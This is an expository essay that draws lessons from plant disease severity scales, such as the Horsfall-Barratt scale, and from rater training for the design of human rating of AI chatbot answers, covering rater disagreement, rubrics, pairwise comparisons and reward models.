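People who treat disagreement as error can point out that experts often reject their own labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items for language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. They identified errors in their own work on 188 of the items, or 37.6 percent. A developer who preserved every original label as a valid perspective would have preserved those errors too. People who hold this view can also argue that a suicidal user's standard of care should not depend on which expert labelled the training data, and that if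 a hospital can require its staff to follow one protocol, a developer can require the same of its raters.

Averaging contested scores can produce a label that nobody believes. If two raters estimate a leaf's disease severity at 10 and 20 percent, the true value may well be near 15 percent. But if Rater C gives a chatbot's answer a 2 for boundaries and Rater A gives it a 4, the average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still a little too directive. The answer may contain no disclaimer at all. Averaging also hides a choice about how chatbots should behave, which someone ought to make openly. Jafari and colleagues add that long discussion may make experts conform without changing their minds, and that wide disagreement is a useful warning that a person should review the case.

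Pressure for agreement can also distort what is being measured. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to make their raters agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same class as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The two views can both be right about the same set of ratings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as the result of a reading of the item that everyone shares, the rater's lasting disagreement with that reading, the item's difficulty, the rater's general tendencies, and temporary causes such as tiredness. Only the lasting disagreement is a difference of opinion about the item. A single rating from each person per item is not enough to separate that disagreement from a temporary slip.

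The researchers tested the idea on the 500 language items, defining error first as departing from the consensus and then as giving a label that the annotator later rejected. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of other items under the first definition, but about a third lower odds under the second. So annotators who disagreed with the majority on an ambiguous sentence mostly stood by their label two months later. The ninefold figure is partly a product of the method, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels, but this less easily explains the annotators' later judgements. The disagreement included considered second readings as well as careless mistakes.

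### Could better measurement have resolved the psychiatrists' disagreement?

The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so the study has no measure of intra-rater reliability, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. Rater C's long run of 2s for boundaries must come from a rule applied consistently. But for active listening and correctness, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement would have appeared if one psychiatrist had rated the same answers twice.

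The rubric's wording could be a simpler explanation for the dispute over boundaries. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". An answer that never mentions being an AI but sensibly suggests seeing a doctor meets half of each description. Rater C's 2 and Rater A's 4 could both follow from the text, depending on which half each rater treated as decisive. The psychiatrists may also hold different views about what a chatbot owes its users, as their interviews suggest. But two raters who disagree about yellow halos would produce the same pattern of scores, and better instructions would settle their disagreement.

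Most of the variation in the boundaries scores probably came from differences in strictness. The three averages imply a V(raters) of about 0.82, while Rater C's scores hardly varied and Rater A used only 3, 4 and 5. Strictness can also explain why Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 for boundaries. Alpha is 0 when raters agree no more than they would if their scores were shuffled. Jafari and colleagues describe the negative value as worse than chance and take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But if one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though neither has ranked any answer above another.

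Range restriction probably lowered the ICCs for the two harm factors. The three psychiatrists' scores lay on average between 0.36 and 0.55 of a point from their mean, depending on which model wrote the answer. That is roughly the spread when one of the three differs from the other two by a point. But most of the answers seemed fairly safe to all three, so scores varied little from one answer to another, and ICCs fall when that variation is small.

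In the rubric Jafari and colleagues print, a 5 on the harm factors means no foreseeable harm, but they read high scores as meaning more harm and conclude that Rater C found the answers both more dangerous and less adequate than the others did. By the printed rubric, Rater C thought the answers safer than either of the other raters did, but gave them the lowest scores on empathy and boundaries. A rater could hold both views, but they don't amount to uniform strictness. Clinical philosophy is also a weaker explanation for the low ICC on correctness, because the rubric defines correctness as conformity with clinical evidence and verifiable facts.

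Other clinicians have agreed much more on a closely related task. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked six licensed clinicians to rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. The clinicians trained beforehand, used a form with 30 specific items, and received general feedback after each set of 30 conversations. Under the rubric, a chatbot that fails to tell or remind the user that it is an AI cannot get the top rating for boundaries, which settles the question that divided Raters A and C.

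The two studies differ in too many ways to show which change mattered. The ratings in the second were spread across all four categories, which tends to raise alpha. All six of its clinicians also worked for one company, which Bentley and colleagues say may have made them more alike. They still disagreed about a quarter of the time, most often between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". Raters can also agree under a rubric without endorsing it. A clinician who thinks that reminders about talking to an AI alienate people in crisis could apply the disclosure rule perfectly and still think it wrong.

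The study had three raters, and only one held each philosophy. Rater C differed from Rater A in years of experience, specialties and methods of therapy as well as in attention to culture, so the study can't show that psychiatrists who share Rater C's outlook would rate as Rater C did. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. The result is convincing evidence that well-qualified experts can discuss a rubric for 90 minutes and still apply it very differently. Their stronger claim is that better measurement would not have helped, but they did not test it.

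### Finding out what kind of disagreement it is

A developer can run that test on a few dozen items before paying for thousands of ratings.

The first step is to give each rater some of the same items again, unannounced and mixed with new ones. Nutter and colleagues waited 24 hours before repeating their turf assessments, but text is easier to remember than turf, so a gap of several weeks is safer. Suppose two psychiatrists typically differ by half a point on active listening. If each one's first and second scores for the same item also differ by half a point, inconsistency could explain the whole gap, and the developer needs clearer items, shorter sessions or more ratings. If each one's scores differ by only a tenth of a point, the disagreement between them is stable and carelessness is ruled out, but it could come from a principle or from a consistent misreading of the rubric.

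Reference items help tell those apart. A test supplies the correct rating for code, and a scan supplies it for leaves. For forecasts and diagnoses, the developer can use old cases with known outcomes and hide the outcomes from raters. Even contested subjects have some items with clear answers, such as a reply that gives a dangerous dose or a wrong number for a crisis line. A rater who gets reference items wrong has a gap in knowledge or attention, which training on such items may close. If every rater gets them right but they still disagree on other items, they probably disagree about something the reference items do not cover. An expert majority should not supply the answers, because anyone who disagreed with the majority would then be wrong by definition.

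The raters should also write a short reason when they give each score, because an interview weeks later may produce a tidier account than the reasoning behind the scores. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators who gave the same type of reason for a language inference item were very likely to choose the same label, so differing reasons may help locate the source of a disagreement. One rater may have overlooked a sentence, which is an error. Two raters may have read a word in the rubric differently, which is a fault in the instructions. Or both may have noticed the same things and weighed them differently. Showing raters each other's reasons without names, as in *VariErr NLI*, lets them withdraw a mistake without having to defend it.

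*Who and What?* (2026) suggests that predicting disagreement from raters' backgrounds, without examining the reasons for it, would miss a lot. Much of the variation in its data came from how individual raters reacted to particular items, not from rater characteristics alone.

The developer then rewrites the instructions wherever the raters' reasons revealed an ambiguity, and asks the raters to score the items again. They should work alone, so that they don't defer to a confident colleague, and should also score some new items, in case they remember the old ones. If there are enough raters, half can keep the old instructions, to show how much of any change comes from practice. For the boundaries factor, the new form could have three questions instead of one: whether the answer says that it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help when the user needs it, and whether the way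 it handles its limits is acceptable for this user.

If the psychiatrists now agree on all three, the old wording probably caused the earlier disagreement. If they still disagree on the first two, which anyone can check against the text, they need more instruction or need to take more care. If they agree on the first two but not the third, they differ about what a chatbot should do, and the developer has to either choose a standard openly or use a method that preserves their different opinions.

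The third question matters even if the new rubric requires disclosure. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling events in videos, warns that higher agreement can mean either less arbitrary variation or the loss of meaningful differences. If a rubric asked only whether the answer mentions being an AI, Raters A and C could agree completely without changing their views about how a chatbot should treat someone in crisis.

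## Choosing the rating scale

A plant pathologist can rate disease as a percentage or pick a class such as "25 to 50 percent". An AI developer can ask raters for a score, a checklist or a choice between two answers. Many plant pathologists have used classes, and the most popular set was based on a theory of perception that nobody had tested on diseased plants.

### Twelve classes of disease

The scale that J. G. Horsfall and R. W. Barratt published in 1945 has 12 classes of severity. The first is exactly 0 percent and the last is exactly 100. The ten classes between them have upper limits of 3, 6, 12, 25, 50, 75, 87, 94, 97 and just under 100 percent. Between 3 and 50 percent, the upper limit of each class is about twice the lower limit. Above 50 percent, the classes get narrower again.

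*Understanding the ramifications of quantitative ordinal scales on accuracy of estimates* (Chiang and Bock, 2021) describes the two assumptions behind this design. Horsfall and Barratt thought that perceived severity rises with the logarithm of actual severity, so that a step from 25 to 50 percent looks no bigger than a step from 6 to 12. They also thought that people look at whichever colour covers less of the leaf. A rater would therefore judge the diseased tissue when severity is below 50 percent and the healthy tissue when it is above, which is why the two halves of the scale mirror each other.

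The inventors told users to average the class numbers and then read the mean severity from a calibration curve, but this gave biased results. If one leaf is in class 2 (0 to 3 percent) and another is in class 8 (75 to 87 percent), the average class is 5, which stands for 12 to 25 percent, but the leaves' average severity is around 41 percent. Researchers now usually replace each class with the midpoint of its range before averaging.

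The class numbers can also be misread. Bock, Gottwald and colleagues (2010), in *Some Consequences of Using the Horsfall-Barratt Scale for Hypothesis Testing*, note that some publications number the classes from 1 to 12 and others from 0 to 11. A 5 means 12 to 25 percent in one version and 25 to 50 percent in the other. Anyone who reads old records with the wrong version will double or halve the estimated disease severity.

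By 2010, publications had cited the 1945 paper at least 561 times. The American university extension site eXtension presents the scale as a way to compensate for human error, because small differences are easier to see near 0 and 100 percent than in the middle.

### Weber's law and Fechner's law

Horsfall and Barratt relied on what they called the Weber-Fechner law, which *Weber-Fechner Law* (2010), an encyclopedia entry, explains is really two laws. Both concern the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in something that a person can detect. The textbook chapter *A.3 Supplement on Psychophysical Scaling* gives Weber's law as:

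just noticeable difference = k × M

Here M is the size of the original stimulus and k is a constant. If k is 0.1, a rater can detect a change of one percentage point on a leaf with 10 percent disease and a change of four points on a leaf with 40 percent.

Fechner added an assumption, that every just noticeable difference feels equally large. Going from 10 to 20 percent takes as many of these steps as going from 20 to 40, so both changes should feel the same. Adding up the steps gives Fechner's law, in which S is the strength of the sensation and c is another constant:

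S = c × log M

Weber's law can hold without Fechner's. A rater's estimates for leaves with 10, 20 and 40 percent disease might average exactly 10, 20 and 40, but scatter four times as widely at 40 percent as at 10. This rater would find differences harder to detect as severity rises, as Weber's law predicts, but the average estimates would still rise in proportion to actual severity. Under Fechner's law, the three averages would be equally spaced.

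*The Rationale for the Horsfall-Barratt Plant Disease Assessment Scale* (Hebert, 1982) was an early critique of the scale. Hebert questioned its reliance on the Weber-Fechner law and its assumptions about what the eye sees, according to *The Nuances of Plant Disease Severity Estimation Using Quantitative Ordinal Scales* (Bock, Del Ponte and Chiang, 2024). In 2006, Nutter and Esker tested the law directly by measuring just noticeable differences for wheat leaf rust and grapevine downy mildew. Their raters could tell apart severities between 25 and 50 percent, which the scale puts in one class. Weber's law held, but Fechner's did not, because estimated severity rose linearly with actual severity. Chiang and Bock say all the evidence so far shows this linear relationship.

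A straight-line relationship between estimated and actual severity doesn't prove that raters perceive disease linearly, because they might perceive it logarithmically and have learned to correct for it. But a scale has to suit the estimates raters write down, and those don't need logarithmic classes.

Horsfall and Barratt predicted that raters' estimates would vary most in the middle of the range, and they were partly right. In *The effect of using a Horsfall-Barratt scale on precision and accuracy* (Forbes and Korva, 1994), 11 people estimated potato late blight as a percentage, and their estimates did vary most there. Several experiments, including Forbes and Jeger's 1987 work with simulated plants, found larger errors at higher severities. However, widening the classes where raters are unsure doesn't make them more certain, and it discards any finer differences they did see.

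### The same pecans rated both ways

In the pecan study, the raters estimated scab as a percentage and later rated the same images on the Horsfall-Barratt scale. Bock and colleagues converted each class to its midpoint and compared both sets of ratings with the measured severities. The table lists the experienced raters' average agreement with those measurements, expressed as Lin's coefficient.

| Actual severity | First set, percentages | First set, classes | Second set, percentages | Second set, classes |
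|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6% | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 6 to 25% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 25 to 75% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Below 25 percent severity, percentages and classes did about equally well, with classes slightly ahead on the first set of images. The experienced raters were also more precise with classes on the moderately diseased fruit in that set (0.75 against 0.67). The only large difference in the table is for fruit with 25 to 75 percent scab in the second set, where agreement was 0.78 with percentages and 0.50 with classes (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 0.10 to 0.49).

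In this range, 23 of the 40 class ratings were wrong, even though the wide classes should have been easy to use, since the right answer was always either "25 to 50" or "50 to 75". When two of the raters estimated percentages for these fruits, their averages were 49.9 and 52.9, against an actual average of 49.3. With classes, their averages were 32.3 and 72.2, so the gap between them grew from three points to 40. Rounding to midpoints can't explain this, because their averages would have been identical if both had always chosen the correct class.

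The scale may not account for all of the decline. Everyone gave percentages first, and the experienced raters did so up to a year before they used the classes. The experts' biases also differed between the two sets of images, so a year could well have changed them. The heavily diseased group had only eight images in each set. The result is good evidence that wide classes don't prevent large errors, but weaker evidence of how much they reduce accuracy.

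Nita, Ellis and Madden avoided the problem of separate sittings in their 2003 strawberry study by converting percentage estimates into Horsfall-Barratt classes themselves. The classes were no more accurate or reliable than the percentages. But the conversion assumes that a rater who thinks "40 percent" would always choose the class containing 40. Forbes and Korva found that people who use class numbers directly tend to treat the steps between them as equal, which biases the average severity further.

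### What a midpoint throws away

A small fungicide trial shows how replacing classes with midpoints can hide a real effect. Suppose the raters make no mistakes at all, and these are the severities on five sprayed and five unsprayed leaves:

| | Severities | True mean | Mean of midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprayed | 27, 30, 33, 36, 39 | 33 | 37.5 |
| Unsprayed | 35, 38, 41, 44, 47 | 41 | 37.5 |

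The fungicide reduced severity by eight points, but all ten leaves are in the class from 25 to 50 percent and get its midpoint, 37.5, so the effect disappears. If every leaf had ten points more disease, the sprayed leaves would still average 37.5. Three of the unsprayed leaves would move into the next class, whose midpoint is 62.5, and the unsprayed average would rise to 52.5. The eight-point effect would then be measured as 15 points.

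Over many leaves, some of these errors cancel out and the rest add scatter. If severities are spread evenly within a class of width w, rounding them to the midpoint adds about w²/12 to the variance. For a class 25 points wide, that is 52. Bock and colleagues fitted a curve to three raters' estimates of citrus canker. For a leaf with 40 percent disease, the curve gives a standard deviation of about 11 points, or a variance of about 120. Rounding raises the variance to 172, so a researcher who uses classes would need roughly 43 percent more leaves to estimate the mean equally well.

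Their own simulation gave a similar figure. They simulated leaves from two treatments whose average severities differed by ten points, added typical rater errors, and tested for a difference 10,000 times with percentages and again with Horsfall-Barratt midpoints. Tests using the midpoints missed the difference more often, and in the worst cases required 50 percent more leaves to detect it as reliably. The simulation assumed that raters always pick the class that matches their estimate, but the pecan raters often picked the wrong one, so the number of extra leaves needed in practice could be higher.

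The variance formula also helps to explain when classes do little harm. If a very inaccurate rater's estimates have a standard deviation of 22, their variance is 484, and rounding adds only 11 percent to it. In the simulation, the most inaccurate raters did about as well with either method, as did raters of lightly diseased leaves (below about 20 percent severity), where the classes are narrow.

### Better classes

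Chiang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *What Interval Characteristics Make a Good Categorical Disease Assessment Scale?*, used simulations to test which rating scales are least likely to miss a difference between treatments. They compared percentage estimates, the Horsfall-Barratt scale, and scales with classes 5 or 10 percentage points wide, with and without extra classes at low severity. The Horsfall-Barratt scale did worst between 20 and 50 percent severity. The plain 10-point scale did worst at 5 percent or less, because it puts leaves with 1 percent and 9 percent disease in the same class. The scales with extra low-severity classes did as well as percentage estimates.

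The 10-point version became a 16-class scale that Chiang and Bock recommend to people who must use classes. The first class is exactly 0 percent. The next six end at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent, and the rest are 10 points wide. A 10-point class adds only about 8 to a variance of 120, according to the variance formula, which is why it reduces precision so little in the middle of the range.

Many raters already round percentages to multiples of 5 or 10, so little may be lost by using a scale with only those values. Hartung and Piepho (2007), in *Are ordinal rating scales better than percent ratings?*, used simulated leaves with mildew to compare percentage scales with 1-point and 5-point steps and a nine-class logarithmic scale. The percentage scales were usually better than the nine classes. They recommended 5-point steps, which raters found more convenient than 1-point steps and which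 were only slightly less precise.

The raters' preferences were a poor guide to which scale worked better. Most of the untrained raters preferred the coarser of the two scales they tried, but all except one did better with the finer scale. The untrained raters were faster with nine classes than with 1-point steps. The trained raters were fastest with 5-point steps, partly because they had trouble remembering the class limits and had to look them up. Chiang and Bock cite another study in which classes saved no time. Even if rating a leaf by class is faster, the researcher may have to rate more leaves and so save no time overall.

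In some studies, the choice of scale made little practical difference. In a maize study, ratings on a nine-class scale were less precise than percentages, but researchers located the same regions of the genome with both. In *Disease severity estimates*, a study of a leaf disease of wheat, converting percentages to Horsfall-Barratt midpoints had little effect on bias, but it lowered Lin's coefficient for most raters, by 0.003 to 0.468. Chiang, Bock and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of rater bias and assessment method on disease severity estimation*, found in simulations that rater bias made researchers miss real differences more than the choice of method did. A good scale can avoid adding error to a rater's judgement, but a rater who sees twice as much disease as there is will report twice as much on any of these scales.

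### Comparisons cancel a rater's strictness

In AI training, the most common format asks a rater for no number at all, only which of two answers is better. Suppose answer A has quality q(A), and a rater's score for it is:

score(A) = q(A) + b + e(A)

Here b is the rater's strictness, negative for a harsh rater and positive for a lenient one, and e(A) is a random error. The same rater's score for answer B has the same b, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

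score(A) − score(B) = q(A) − q(B) + e(A) − e(B)

This works even if the rater's strictness changes from month to month, as long as it stays the same while the rater judges both answers.

The cancellation fails if different people score the two answers, because the difference in scores then includes how much stricter one rater is than the other. In the mental health study by Jafari and colleagues, Rater A's scores for boundaries averaged about 1.7 points higher than Rater C's. If a developer derived a preference by comparing Rater A's score for one answer with Rater C's score for another, Rater A's answer would start with that lead. The reward model would then learn partly from which psychiatrist scored each answer.

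Raters also differ in how much of a scale they use. A rater who stretches every difference by a factor c gives answer A a score of c × q(A) + b + e(A), and subtracting B's score from A's leaves c × (q(A) − q(B)) plus the random errors. Recording only the winner removes much of the effect of c as well, since doubling a difference doesn't change which answer scores higher. A rater who exaggerates differences and one who mostly stays near the middle of the scale can therefore make the same choices.

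A comparison records which answer the rater preferred, but not by how much. If three answers have qualities of 80, 76 and 30, a careful rater prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. Both choices look the same in the data, although one gap is 4 points and the other is 46. Comparisons also don't show whether either answer is good. If both answers in a pair recommend a dangerous dose, the rater still picks a winner, and training raises its score relative to the other.

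A reward model can recover some of the lost magnitude from how often raters disagree, since they split more evenly on close pairs. But the reward gap also depends on how much random error the raters make. In the earlier example of two answers 3 points apart, raters whose random error had a standard deviation of 10 chose the better one 58 percent of the time, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into a reward gap of 0.34. If the standard deviation were 2, they would choose it 86 percent of the time, and the gap would be 1.78, about five times as large for the same difference in quality. A developer who trains one reward model on both programming questions, where experts judge consistently, and essays, where they don't, could end up with a model that rewards small improvements in code more than equal improvements in writing.

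### Scores, strength of preference and checklists

Some developers keep the magnitude by asking raters how strongly they prefer the winner, from "slightly better" to "much better". They can then require a larger reward gap for a stronger preference by subtracting a margin m from the gap d before calculating the training penalty. With a gap of 1.1 and no margin, the penalty for a correctly predicted choice is 0.29. If "much better" has a margin of 1, the penalty is 0.64, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

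The developer has to choose the size of that margin. Plant pathologists can replace the class "25 to 50 percent" with 37.5 because the class has limits on a scale that everyone shares. "Much better" has no such limits, so a margin of 1 is a guess. Asking raters how much better one answer is also brings back the stretching factor c, because one rater may say "much better" where another says "slightly better" about the same difference. Strictness still cancels as long as the rater sees both answers together.

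Scores from 1 to 7 show how good each answer is as well as which is better, so a developer can see when both answers in a pair are bad. They also produce many comparisons from few judgements. Scoring ten answers to the same question takes ten judgements and gives 45 pairs, but many of those pairs will be ties if the answers are similar. Suppose a rater gives 10 percent of answers a 4, 40 percent a 5, 40 percent a 6 and 10 percent a 7. Two randomly chosen answers then get the same score 34 percent of the time, so about 30 of the 45 pairs have a winner. The rater is mostly choosing between two of the seven scores, much as the plain 10-point scale put nearly all lightly diseased leaves in one class.

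Averaging such scores treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 5 to 6. This may not matter much when testing whether one group of outputs scores higher than another. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, a simulation study, found that standard statistical tests lose only a little power on rating scales compared with continuous measurements, and suggested using samples about 25 percent larger to compensate. But detecting a difference does not show how large it is. If one model's average score rises from 5.2 to 5.6 and another's rises from 2.2 to 2.6, the scores alone don't show whether their answers improved by the same amount.

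*Ratings are overrated!*, an article on human-computer interaction, goes further and argues that rating questionnaires are fundamentally flawed. It proposes asking people for rankings instead. Its argument is stronger when the goal is to learn which of several outputs people prefer than when it is to decide whether any of them is good enough to release.

A rubric checklist replaces one broad score with several yes-or-no questions. Raters don't have to translate an impression into a number, and two raters who disagree can see which questions they answered differently. A strict rater still says no in more borderline cases, and the effect on a comparison between two answers doesn't cancel unless the same rater marks both. Checklists also produce ties. Four equally weighted criteria allow only five possible totals, and an answer that fails only by omitting a laboratory test gets the same 0.75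 as one that fails only by recommending a banned pesticide.

Adding up the criteria gives each one a weight, even if the developer never chooses any, because a plain sum weights them equally. Plant pathologists have had trouble with a similar sum, the disease severity index. They add the class numbers of all the leaves, divide by the highest possible total, and multiply by 100. If ten leaves each have 4 percent disease and the pathologist uses Horsfall-Barratt classes numbered from 0 to 11, every leaf is in class 2. The index is 20/110, or 18 percent, more than four times the actual severity. Averaging the midpoints of the classes' percentage ranges would give 4.5 percent. A developer who adds up rubric points can make an equally large error, but has no equivalent of measured severity to check the total against.

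### A percentage of what?

Percentages work well for rating leaf disease because 40 percent refers to a definite share of the leaf. A rater can picture it, a scanner can measure it, and it means twice as much disease as 20 percent. Helpfulness has no such unit, so the plant studies don't show that AI raters should score it from 0 to 100. Two experts who both write 70 may mean different things, and an answer scored 80 isn't twice as helpful as one scored 40. A 0 to 100 scale might still let raters record finer distinctions than a 1 to 7 scale, but the experiments on leaves can't show whether those distinctions would be real.

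Some properties of AI outputs have natural units. A rater can count the factual errors in an answer, or estimate what share of its claims the cited documents support. The plant evidence applies more directly to these properties, and a developer should ask for the number before resorting to classes such as "few" and "many".

The case against the Horsfall-Barratt scale applies more widely than the case for percentages. The scale's inventors decided in advance which differences people could see and set the classes to match. A developer who chooses five classes because experts supposedly can't distinguish more is making a similar assumption, and can test it as Nutter and Esker did. For example, the developer could add between one and eight factual errors to good answers, then ask raters which of two versions is worse. If raters can reliably tell one error from two but not seven from eight, the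 scale needs its finest distinctions among the better answers.

### Choosing and piloting a format

The purpose of the ratings should decide the format. If the developer only needs to train a reward model to rank answers to the same question, comparisons by one rater in one sitting are a good default, because they remove differences in raters' strictness without statistical modelling. Adding the option "neither is acceptable" keeps the most important information about absolute quality. To decide whether a model is safe to release, or to track its quality over several months, a developer needs scores or a checklist. If the quality can be split into separate facts that a rater can check, a checklist is usually better than a broad score. The clinicians who agreed well on suicide conversations used this kind of checklist, though it may not have been the main reason they agreed.

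Whatever the format, raters should record the finest judgement they can make reliably, because an analyst can merge classes afterwards but can't split them. A rater can make a fine judgement in two stages. Chiang and Bock describe an app for a disease of table beet in which the user first picks a class and then a severity within it. The version with evenly spaced classes was more accurate than the one based on the Horsfall-Barratt scale. Someone rating AI answers could likewise first choose "acceptable" and then say whether the answer is near the top or bottom of that class.

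A pilot can use 50 to 100 outputs from the model that the developer plans to train. If more than half of them get the same score, the scale needs more classes around that score, even if some classes elsewhere stay nearly empty. Rater C gave nearly every chatbot answer a 2 for boundaries, and so used little more than one of the five classes. Plant pathologists likewise added classes below 10 percent because most of their leaves fall in that range.

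A comparison of two formats should have the same raters judge the same outputs with both, as Dsouza and Kovatchev did with single ratings and paired choices. Half of the raters should start with each format so that practice and fatigue don't favour either one, as they may have in the pecan study. A gap of a few weeks between the two rounds makes it harder for raters to remember their earlier answers.

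Raw agreement is a misleading way to choose a rating scale because chance agreement differs between scales. Two raters who choose at random agree on 50 percent of paired comparisons, but they would agree on only 34 percent of 1-to-7 scores with the distribution described above. So 60 percent agreement on scores covers 39 percent of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, while 65 percent agreement on pairs covers only 30 percent. Wider classes also raise agreement without improving judgement, since estimates of 27 and 48 percent count as agreement when both fall in a class from 25 to 50 percent.

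A developer comparing rating formats should give each format the same number of paid hours rather than the same number of judgements, because a rater can read and score ten answers in about the time it takes to read five separate pairs. The developer can then train one reward model on each set of labels and test both on the same pairs of answers. These should be pairs where a program, a known outcome or a deliberately added error shows which answer is better. Testing each reward model on held-out labels in its own format would favour whichever labels are easiest to predict.

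After the pilot, the scale should stay fixed for as long as possible. Kranz suggested setting a disease scale according to the highest severity a pathologist is likely to meet, but Chiang and Bock think it inappropriate to keep changing the number of classes from one assessment to the next. AI developers will also be tempted to change their scale as their models improve and more outputs score near the top. If they change it, the raters should score the same few hundred outputs on both versions, and the records should include the wording of each class alongside its number.

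## Selecting, instructing and training raters

Because no scale can correct a rater's bias, plant pathologists have also tried to get better ratings by choosing experienced raters, explaining the symptoms, letting raters practise with feedback, and giving them pictures of specimens with known severities. All of these can help, and novices usually gain more than experts do.

### Experience

*Comparison of Assessment of Citrus Canker Foliar Symptoms by Experienced and Inexperienced Raters* (Bock, Parker and colleagues, 2009) compared five plant pathologists with 23 people who had no experience of assessing disease. The raters viewed 200 images of citrus leaves and estimated the number of spots, the percentage of the leaf that was dead, and the percentage that was either dead or yellow. The two groups were about equally precise on the number of spots. On dead area, the actual values accounted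 for 61 percent of the variation in the pathologists' estimates but only 45 percent in the novices'. On dead and yellow area together, the figures were 73 percent for the pathologists and 58 percent for the novices.

Experience helped people estimate an area but made little difference when they estimated the number of spots. A developer may find a similar difference between the items in a rubric. Checking whether an answer mentions a laboratory test is close to counting, and a careful novice may do it as well as a pathologist, but judging whether the recommended treatment suits the disease probably requires the pathologist.

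Experience is a poor predictor of how well an individual will rate. One teenage novice in the pecan study had less bias on moderately diseased fruit than any of the five veterans. In a field trial reported in Newton and Hackett (1994), *Subjective components of mildew assessment on spring barley*, one experienced assessor and three beginners scored the same plots for mildew, using the same written key. On the 60 plots with little nitrogen fertiliser, one beginner was within half a point of the experienced assessor 80 percent of the time, compared with 53 and 33 percent for the other two. The three beginners were equally inexperienced and had the same brief training, so their scores were the only basis for choosing which of them to keep.

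### Qualifying tests

A developer can test candidates on reference items, whose correct ratings are known independently of the raters, but short tests often give the wrong result. Suppose the test has 40 items and the pass mark is 80 percent. A candidate who would get 75 percent right in the long run passes about three times in ten, and one who would get 85 percent right fails about one time in seven. With 200 items and the same pass mark, the weaker candidate passes about 6 percent of the time.

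People who pass will also tend to do a little worse at work than on the test, because some of them passed by luck. The developer should therefore estimate their accuracy from fresh items after hiring them. Another reason to do so is that a rater's bias can change. In the pecan study, one expert's large bias on the first set of images had mostly disappeared by the second.

Many developers lack reference items and screen candidates by how well they agree with existing raters. Bardsley and Ngugi (2013), in *Reliability and accuracy of visual methods to quantify severity of foliar bacterial spot*, found that experience and natural ability affected accuracy more than they affected reliability. Screening by agreement would therefore miss some of the difference between good and poor raters. It would also reject a candidate who is right when the existing raters are wrong.

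### Instruction

Bardsley and Ngugi compared the effects of computer training and instruction by a person on three groups of raters with different levels of experience. The groups rated sets of at least 103 peach or nectarine leaves, with disease severity ranging from 0 to 100 percent. The largest improvement came from explaining the symptoms to inexperienced raters. This makes sense because people can't estimate how much of a leaf is diseased until they know which marks are disease.

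In the citrus study, raters' agreement with the measurements depended heavily on what they were estimating. For dead and yellow area together, individual raters scored between 0.80 and 0.95 on Lin's coefficient. For dead area alone, the same raters scored between 0.19 and 0.84 on the same leaves, and they greatly overestimated the area. They may have included part of the yellow halo, which clearer instructions could correct. But the dead area is also smaller and probably varied less from leaf to leaf, which would lower the coefficient even if raters knew exactly what to count.

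Written criteria can also mislead people who follow them closely. The key in the barley trial defined its lowest scores by counts, such as three mildew colonies per shoot or five per leaf, and scores of 4 and above by the share of the lower leaves that looked infected. The two beginners who scored the low-nitrogen plots much higher than the experienced assessor also took much longer. Newton and Hackett think the beginners were applying the key more precisely, and that its detailed wording for low scores prevented useful judgement. They rewrote the low scores as percentages of the lower leaves, but had not yet tested them.

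Rubrics for AI answers can have the same fault. If a 2 means "cites at least one source" and a 4 means "well supported", a rater who reads the rubric literally and an experienced one may disagree about an answer with six irrelevant citations. Each level should describe a different amount of the same quality.

Good instructions for rating leaves define where healthy tissue ends, describe conditions that look similar, and list common errors. Raters learn, for example, that most people overestimate light disease and favour multiples of 5 and 10. An equivalent guide for AI raters would list the kinds of error that count, give examples of borderline cases, and warn that a confident tone can make a wrong answer look right.

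### Practice with immediate feedback

Since the mid-1980s, plant pathologists have used computer programs to train raters. A program displays a leaf, the rater estimates the severity of the disease, and the program then shows the actual value. Newton and Hackett tested one such program, DISTRAIN, on 12 people. Each person first estimated the severity of 50 lightly diseased leaves without feedback, then rated another 50 and saw the correct answer after each one.

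Newton and Hackett fitted a straight line to each assessor's estimates, leaving out the first five leaves with feedback. The table shows what six of the assessors would typically estimate for a leaf with 10 percent disease, based on those lines. It also shows the share of the variation in their estimates that actual severity accounted for.

| Assessor | Estimate for a 10% leaf, no feedback | Estimate for a 10% leaf, with feedback | Variation accounted for, no feedback | Variation accounted for, with feedback |
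|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 33% | 9% | 65% | 65% |
| M | 32% | 8% | 68% | 70% |
| D | 20% | 11% | 77% | 88% |
| B | 17% | 11% | 88% | 82% |
| E | 10% | 9% | 86% | 85% |
| L | 5% | 9% | 73% | 81% |

Feedback reduced bias in most of the 12 people, but only four became much more precise. Newton and Hackett measured precision by random error as a share of the total variation in a person's estimates. Assessor I's estimates were triple the actual severity before feedback and close to it afterwards, but actual severity accounted for 65 percent of the variation in them both times. Feedback corrected the size of the estimates, but they followed the differences between leaves no more closely than before. People learned quickly, since the errors tended to be largest on the first five leaves.

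This suggests that feedback would help people who score AI answers more than people who compare them, because comparisons already cancel most of the bias that feedback corrected here. Raters who often pick the worse of two close answers will benefit from being told the correct choice only if they can learn what they overlooked. Feedback on comparisons should therefore explain why one answer is better, for example by pointing out the sentence in the other that contains a false claim.

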